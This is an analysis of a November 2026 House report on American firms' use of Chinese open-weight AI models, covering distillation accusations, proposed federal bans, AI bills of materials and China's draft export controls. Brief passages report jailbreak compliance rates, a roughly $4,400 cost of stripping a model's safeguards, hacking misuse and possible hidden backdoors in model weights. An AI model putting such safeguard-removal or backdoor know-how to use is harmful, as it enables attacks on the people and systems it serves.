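The House Committees' November report cites one real case as a warning. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The committee wrote that, "according to public reports", the attacker had used an open-source tool from China for testing network security that ran on a DeepSeek model.

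With that wording, the committee was passing on reports of the link, not presenting its own finding. If the reports are accurate, a Chinese model helped in a serious crime, but it would still be unclear how much the model contributed or whether the attacker could have done the same with an American one. The tool's Chinese origin doesn't identify the attacker either, since anyone can download open-source software. The breaches also don't contradict Lambert's observation about GLM-5.3, because the reports name DeepSeek.

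### The September advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation, according to the summary in WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory concerns the dispute over how Chinese labs train their models and adds little about how the finished models behave.

The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and said the Chinese government probably knew about them, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Saying the government knew is a weaker claim than saying it directed or controlled the tactics. MeriTalk reported that the companies had targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so the accusation no longer depended mainly on Anthropic's account of its own traffic.

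If the agencies are right, distillation may help explain why Chinese models have become so capable, and it would make the risk of misuse grow faster. Distillation would not cause a model to send data to China or plant flaws in the code it writes.

### How American models compare

American models fail some of these tests too. They complied with 8 percent of the jailbroken requests in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, and Irregular had seen closed models carry out multistage attacks, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Judged by hacking ability alone, the American models are more dangerous. The difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how customers use their hosted models, block requests and close accounts.

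This difference also affects how to read CAISI's comparisons. In its tests of security and safeguards, CAISI used the American models as customers get them, including any filters the developer runs around the model. It tested the Chinese models without extra filters, as a company would download them. The comparison realistically reflects the choice between buying Claude and downloading Kimi. But some of the gap comes from how the companies release their models, and an American open-weight model would also come without those filters.

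A company that hosts a model itself can add filters, which would help against careless use by its staff and against hijacking, but would not affect copies run by other people.

The test results are also old. CAISI's DeepSeek figures come from 2025, Booz Allen tested Kimi K2.5 before Moonshot released K3, and Zhipu has already followed GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.4. A new version can be safer or less safe than the last, so a buyer needs results for the exact model it plans to use. Old results still apply where the old version is in use, because downloaded weights don't update themselves. A company still running the copy of R1-0528 it installed in 2025 has the weakness that CAISI measured.

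## The November 2026 House report and the measures proposed in both countries

The chairmen of the two House committees published a joint report on November 20, 2026. Its first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy, but much of their use is hard to trace. A company that does not know it is using a Chinese model cannot look up that model's test results.

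The 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, has a classified annex. The fullest public summary is *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read roughly the first 20 pages. The site found no allegation in those pages that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken a law. In the headline of their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the chairmen accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

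### What the investigators relied on

Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash handed over documents and briefed committee staff. The investigators also had written answers and internal test records. The chairmen received classified briefings, held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, and consulted American AI developers and cybersecurity executives. Their list of sources, in the foreword that the House Homeland Security Committee published, includes no Chinese developer.

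The evidence from the companies is the most valuable part of the report because little of it was public before. Outsiders can't check the classified material, and the American AI developers the chairmen consulted compete with the Chinese labs. But the three companies are a poor guide to how widely Chinese models are used, because the inquiry examined each one after its use of a Chinese model had become public. The chairmen themselves called the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

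### What the companies disclosed

Airbnb told the investigators that it used adapted versions of Qwen for two customer support jobs. According to IANS, one version runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both run on a service provider's servers in the United States.

Together these jobs come to about 120 million tasks a year. That seems at odds with Airbnb's statement to CNBC in July that its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models. Both could be true if Airbnb was counting models or spending rather than tasks, since summarizing a phone call is cheap, routine work. The published figures don't show what share of Airbnb's AI work runs on Qwen.

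DoorDash disclosed much wider use of Chinese models than its co-founder's post about code review had suggested. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved 25 Chinese "model families" and deployed them in a "non-trivial" way. It set the threshold for "non-trivial" at $5,000 in computing and operating costs per family.

The count of 25 families may overstate the variety of models DoorDash used. If the models came from only six developers, DoorDash must have counted about four families for each, so it was probably treating successive generations of one model as separate families. The threshold is also low for a company of DoorDash's size. If every family only just met it, all 25 would have cost $125,000 to run, though the true total could be many times higher.

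DoorDash also estimated how hard the models would be to replace, which the chairmen had asked about in July. It said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses to a different model almost immediately.

Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had never paid one. This is good evidence for the chairmen's first finding. A search of the two companies' accounts would find no payments to Alibaba or Moonshot, even though Airbnb uses Qwen hundreds of thousands of times a day. For the same reason, sanctions against paying a Chinese lab would not, on their own, stop either company from using models it had already downloaded.

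The chairmen did not include Anysphere in the statement about payments. That fits Moonshot's March statement about a commercial partnership through Fireworks AI. It is not publicly known whether any of Anysphere's money reached Moonshot.

Anysphere's own evidence is the thinnest of the three in public accounts of the report. The chairmen cited the company's technical report and press coverage for the origin of Composer 2, not its briefing. The April letter had asked for Anysphere's internal messages about when to disclose that origin. Those messages would have revealed more than the origin itself, which the company had already confirmed.

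### The five findings

The chairmen cited downloads to show how widely Americans use Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. An earlier study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face put the share at 17.1 percent, so it has probably risen steeply, even if the two counts used different methods. But people all over the world download from the site, so the figure doesn't show how much of the use is American.

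The second finding, that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, is the best supported. It matches what Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash had each said publicly before the inquiry reached them. The chairmen added that the United States had no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

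The chairmen's third finding goes further than the public evidence. They wrote that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, relying on the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The advisory supports the claim that Chinese labs distilled American models on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the finished models.

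In the same finding, the chairmen cite a Forbes figure, which they did not confirm, that American data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs. These firms pay people to write, correct and rank examples for training. If the figure is roughly right, a good deal of the Chinese labs' progress comes from work they buy openly from American suppliers, not from theft.

Fourth, the chairmen described open weights as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They quoted an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy had written about combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen also pointed to developers that run at a heavy loss with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing.

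These documents are strong evidence that the Chinese government wants Chinese models to spread, but weaker evidence of why any one lab publishes its weights. A lab that few foreigners have heard of has a commercial reason to publish them anyway, and Meta released the weights of its Llama models without instruction from the US government.

The last finding is that the risks are growing. The chairmen cited research on insecure code and the tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. They also gave an estimate of about $4,400 for the cost of removing that model's safeguards. The removal lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

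In the foreword, they concluded that Americans could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their example was a gap of about five months between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI had estimated six to seven months. The gap was therefore still about as long as people had assumed, but a six-month-old model could now be more dangerous.

The chairmen also examined Chinese military purchasing records. A July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The chairmen wrote that major American companies were using some of the same model families. The records show that the Chinese army finds the models useful, but that doesn't make an American company's copy more dangerous, since any army can download open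 weights. A developer that works directly for the military would be a more serious concern, and the chairmen covered Zhipu and the army's cyberspace force in a separate annex.

### The comparison with Huawei, ZTE and DJI

The chairmen opened the report by citing the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as a warning. In 2012, the House intelligence committee called the companies' equipment a direct threat to American networks. Phone carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it.

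Their other example was the drone maker DJI. By the time the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones in December 2025, police departments, farmers and power grid operators were using DJI's cheap drones. "In each case, the warning came early," the chairmen wrote, and the response came "far too late".

Chinese AI models are spreading for the same reasons, and each company's decision to adopt them is also sensible on its own. But the comparison with network equipment is much weaker when it comes to what the maker can do after delivery. A carrier depends on the maker of its network equipment for software updates, and the equipment carries other people's calls and data. The maker, or a government with power over it, could try to use an update to intercept traffic or shut the network down.

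Alibaba and Moonshot have no such opportunity with model weights on an American server, although the weights could contain a hidden behavior from the start. The Huawei comparison fits hosted access better, because a company that sends its prompts to DeepSeek's servers relies on a Chinese supplier with every request.

AI models are also easier to replace than telecom equipment, which workers have to remove from towers. The chairmen wrote that removing embedded foreign technology takes years and costs billions, but that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash's evidence suggests that replacement would usually be faster than that, since the company could switch most uses almost at once.

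Cursor would have more trouble because it would have to repeat much of its own training on a new base model. But it replaces its models often, and it could start each new version from a different base model.

The chairmen are right that AI is the harder case in one respect. Unlike rural carriers, which knew who made their radios, Cursor's customers didn't know whose model was processing their code. An inspector trying to remove every copy of Kimi would have no reliable way to find them.

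The chairmen used the comparison to argue for acting now, before replacement becomes expensive. That is reasonable for models deeply embedded in other systems, like the one at DoorDash that could take six months to replace. Waiting adds much less expense when a company can switch models almost immediately. The case for acting now therefore depends on how many American companies have deeply embedded models, and DoorDash's estimate covers only one company.

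### The American open-weight initiative

The chairmen made 12 recommendations in five groups. They want the United States to build an American alternative, know which models are running, share threat information and strengthen defenses, penalize illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. The group on building an alternative comes first but takes up little more than a page, while the one on threat information and defenses takes up about five pages.

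The initiative would be a national effort to develop models that companies can download and adapt. This would address the second finding and make the other recommendations easier to carry out, since a company told to give up Qwen would have an alternative.

Price is a problem, however. The chairmen believe Chinese developers are selling below cost with state support, and an American developer that gives away its weights still has to recover its training costs. Public money could cover the shortfall, but the government would have to keep paying, because an open-weight model loses much of its appeal within a year.

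The initiative would also not reduce misuse and might increase it. Criminals could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model just as they can from GLM-5.3, and the US government could not recall the model.

### A bill of materials for AI

Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the chairmen addressed the problem that Cursor's customers faced in March. They proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers could trace where each one came from. Software companies already make similar lists of the code components in their programs, which help customers quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The chairmen also recommended a model provenance standard, which would set out how to record a model's origin.

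For Composer 2, the list might name Kimi K2.5 as the base model, Moonshot as its developer and Fireworks as the host. A bank that used Cursor could then look up the security tests for Kimi, or refuse the product. Anysphere could easily have provided this information, because it knew all of it on launch day.

Deciding how far back the list should go would be harder. The model from Thinking Machines was trained on data generated by Kimi K2.5 but contains none of Kimi's weights. A standard that left out such cases would miss one way that one model's behavior can spread to another, but including them might require developers to trace data they bought from other companies years earlier.

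A bill of materials also depends on honest suppliers. Fynn discovered Kimi inside Cursor because the company had left the model's name in its traffic, and a supplier that wanted to hide a model's origin would be more careful. The list would work best with suppliers that fail to disclose a model out of carelessness or embarrassment, which may be the more common reasons.

### The bar on federal and sensitive work

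The most restrictive recommendation would ban models from Chinese developers in federal systems and in work for the government, with waivers only in narrow cases. It would also keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. According to Bot Mutiny and IANS, the ban would apply to work done under a federal contract, not to everything a contractor does. For example, a defense company could not use Composer 2 to write code for a government project, but its staff might still use it on commercial software.

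This measure is much narrower than the general ban analysts discussed with CNBC in July. It would probably not affect Airbnb's support assistant or most of what DoorDash does, so two of the three companies in the report's case studies could continue largely as before. Cursor would face more pressure, because a large customer may not want to monitor which model its programmers use on each project and could find it simpler to drop the tool.

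Earlier proposals show how waivers might work. MeriTalk reported that under the No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar introduced with a Democratic colleague, agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use restricted AI. The House Rules Committee (2025) posted an amendment with exceptions for scientific research, testing and evaluation, counterterrorism or counterintelligence, and cases where a ban would endanger a critical function. Any workable version needs the testing exception, because CAISI has to run Chinese models to find their flaws.

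The government could also begin restricting foreign AI components without a new law. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a contract clause on language models that includes such restrictions. In comments dated August 3, the technology trade group ACT (2026) asked the agency to replace the clause's "absolute" wording with a risk-based standard. The group also wanted an exemption for open-weight developers that don't host their models, and help for small businesses. It objected to making contractors pass the government's terms on to all their suppliers.

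ACT represents companies that would have to comply, so its complaint about the burden is no surprise. But its request to tie the rules to the sensitivity of the data is a good one, because a contractor that uses Qwen to edit a public brochure poses much less risk than one that uses it to write code for a weapons system.

### Which measures need a law

Federal agencies could begin most of this work under powers they already have. They would need Congress mainly to provide money, bind private companies and make the rules last.

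| Measure | Possible under existing powers | Likely to need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| American open-weight initiative | Coordination with companies, use of existing research budgets | Large new funding |
| Provenance standard | A voluntary standard from NIST | A duty on private companies to follow it |
| AI bill of materials | A requirement in federal contracts | A requirement for products sold to private buyers |
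| Bar on federal systems and contract work | Purchasing rules such as the draft GSA clause | A permanent ban that a later administration could not drop |
| Bar on high-risk infrastructure functions | Rules in sectors where a regulator has the authority | A uniform rule for all sectors |
| Systematic testing of Chinese models | More tests by CAISI | A lasting duty to test and publish |
| Costs for illicit distillation | Trade blacklists and sanctions | New penalties written for distillation |

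The approach in the last row is not very promising, because limits on American supplies do little to hinder a lab that has the chips and data it needs. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3. Scrutinizing American sales of labeled training data, as the chairmen urge, could have more effect because the suppliers are American companies subject to American law.

Measures that require Congress have little time left. The Select Committee's mandate expires on December 31, and bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

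### Reactions to the proposals

None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the report. He told Smalley that it explained the danger of the United States failing to compete seriously in cheap open models, and predicted that companies and utilities would always "ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

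 That is too harsh on Airbnb, which kept its data on American servers, and on DoorDash, which had an approval process for its models.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, has gone a little further than the chairmen. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he urged the government to ban Chinese models for agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He argued that the models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". He is right about the limits of audits, but audits of American models have the same limits.

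Parts of the technology industry support the first recommendation more than the restrictions. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) says that American leadership in AI will depend on whether the country "builds a strong, open ecosystem", not on a single frontier model. It compares open weights to open-source software, which American companies, scientists and the military rely on. Microsoft would benefit from such an ecosystem because it sells the computing that companies need to run open models.

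Beijing does not appear to have answered the November report directly, but it had already rejected the accusation behind the third finding. On September 9, the day after the American agencies' advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress came from self-reliance and called for cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). She said she had not read the specific reports, so she was not rebutting their evidence. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

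### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A bill with some of the same aims was already in the House when the chairmen published their report. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on August 27, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). Five days later, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it. The committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists it among the 12 bills on that day's agenda, most of them about other technologies such as memory chips and quantum computing.

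According to Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models by identifying what holds companies back and working with American firms. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that the department would also publicize the risks of Chinese models. This approach resembles what the analysts Kyle Chan and Daniel Remler suggested in July, and it leaves the choice of model to each company.

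Its main weakness is that it promotes the adoption of American models more than their development. If the best American open-weight model ranks tenth, as the chairmen reported, companies are avoiding it because they have better models to choose from, not because of an obstacle the Commerce Department could remove. Publishing the risks of Chinese models would help buyers more, if the department tested current versions.

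After the September vote, the bill still needed approval from the full committee, the House, the Senate and the president. PolicySoup lists it at the committee stage, although its page doesn't record the subcommittee vote and may be out of date. The bill had not become law by early December.

### China's draft export controls

While American lawmakers discussed how to keep Chinese models out, Beijing was considering how much to restrict their release abroad. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) recounts speculation since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that the government would force Chinese labs to close their models. But the open releases continued, and Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, a day early. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who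 now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such releases.

On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

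Under these terms, Airbnb could keep its Qwen models and DoorDash its copy of Kimi K2.6, because their weights are already public. The next versions might need a license, possibly a simplified one. Beijing could then delay or refuse a release it considered too valuable or too dangerous.

Unlike the American order of June 12, which made Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5, China's draft would let foreigners keep sending prompts to a restricted model hosted in China. It would control copies that run abroad. An American company that wanted the newest restricted model might therefore have to send its prompts to the developer's servers, the arrangement with the greatest risk to its data.

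The proposal supports the chairmen's warning that Beijing could limit access once foreign companies relied on its models. It is harder to reconcile with their claim that China spreads open weights to create dependence, since licensing would slow the spread. Beijing may want both influence abroad and control over its strongest models, and the exemptions suggest that it is trying to gain some control while keeping most of its influence. If Beijing did hold back models with dangerous hacking abilities, it would also reduce the misuse that the chairmen fear.

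The list was apparently still a draft in early December. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it already had some effect because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final version replaces it.

These controls apply to what leaves China, not to the foreign software that Chinese programmers use. Beijing does not appear to have followed up the NVDB's July advice with a binding rule on coding tools such as Claude Code, so employers still largely decide whether to allow them.
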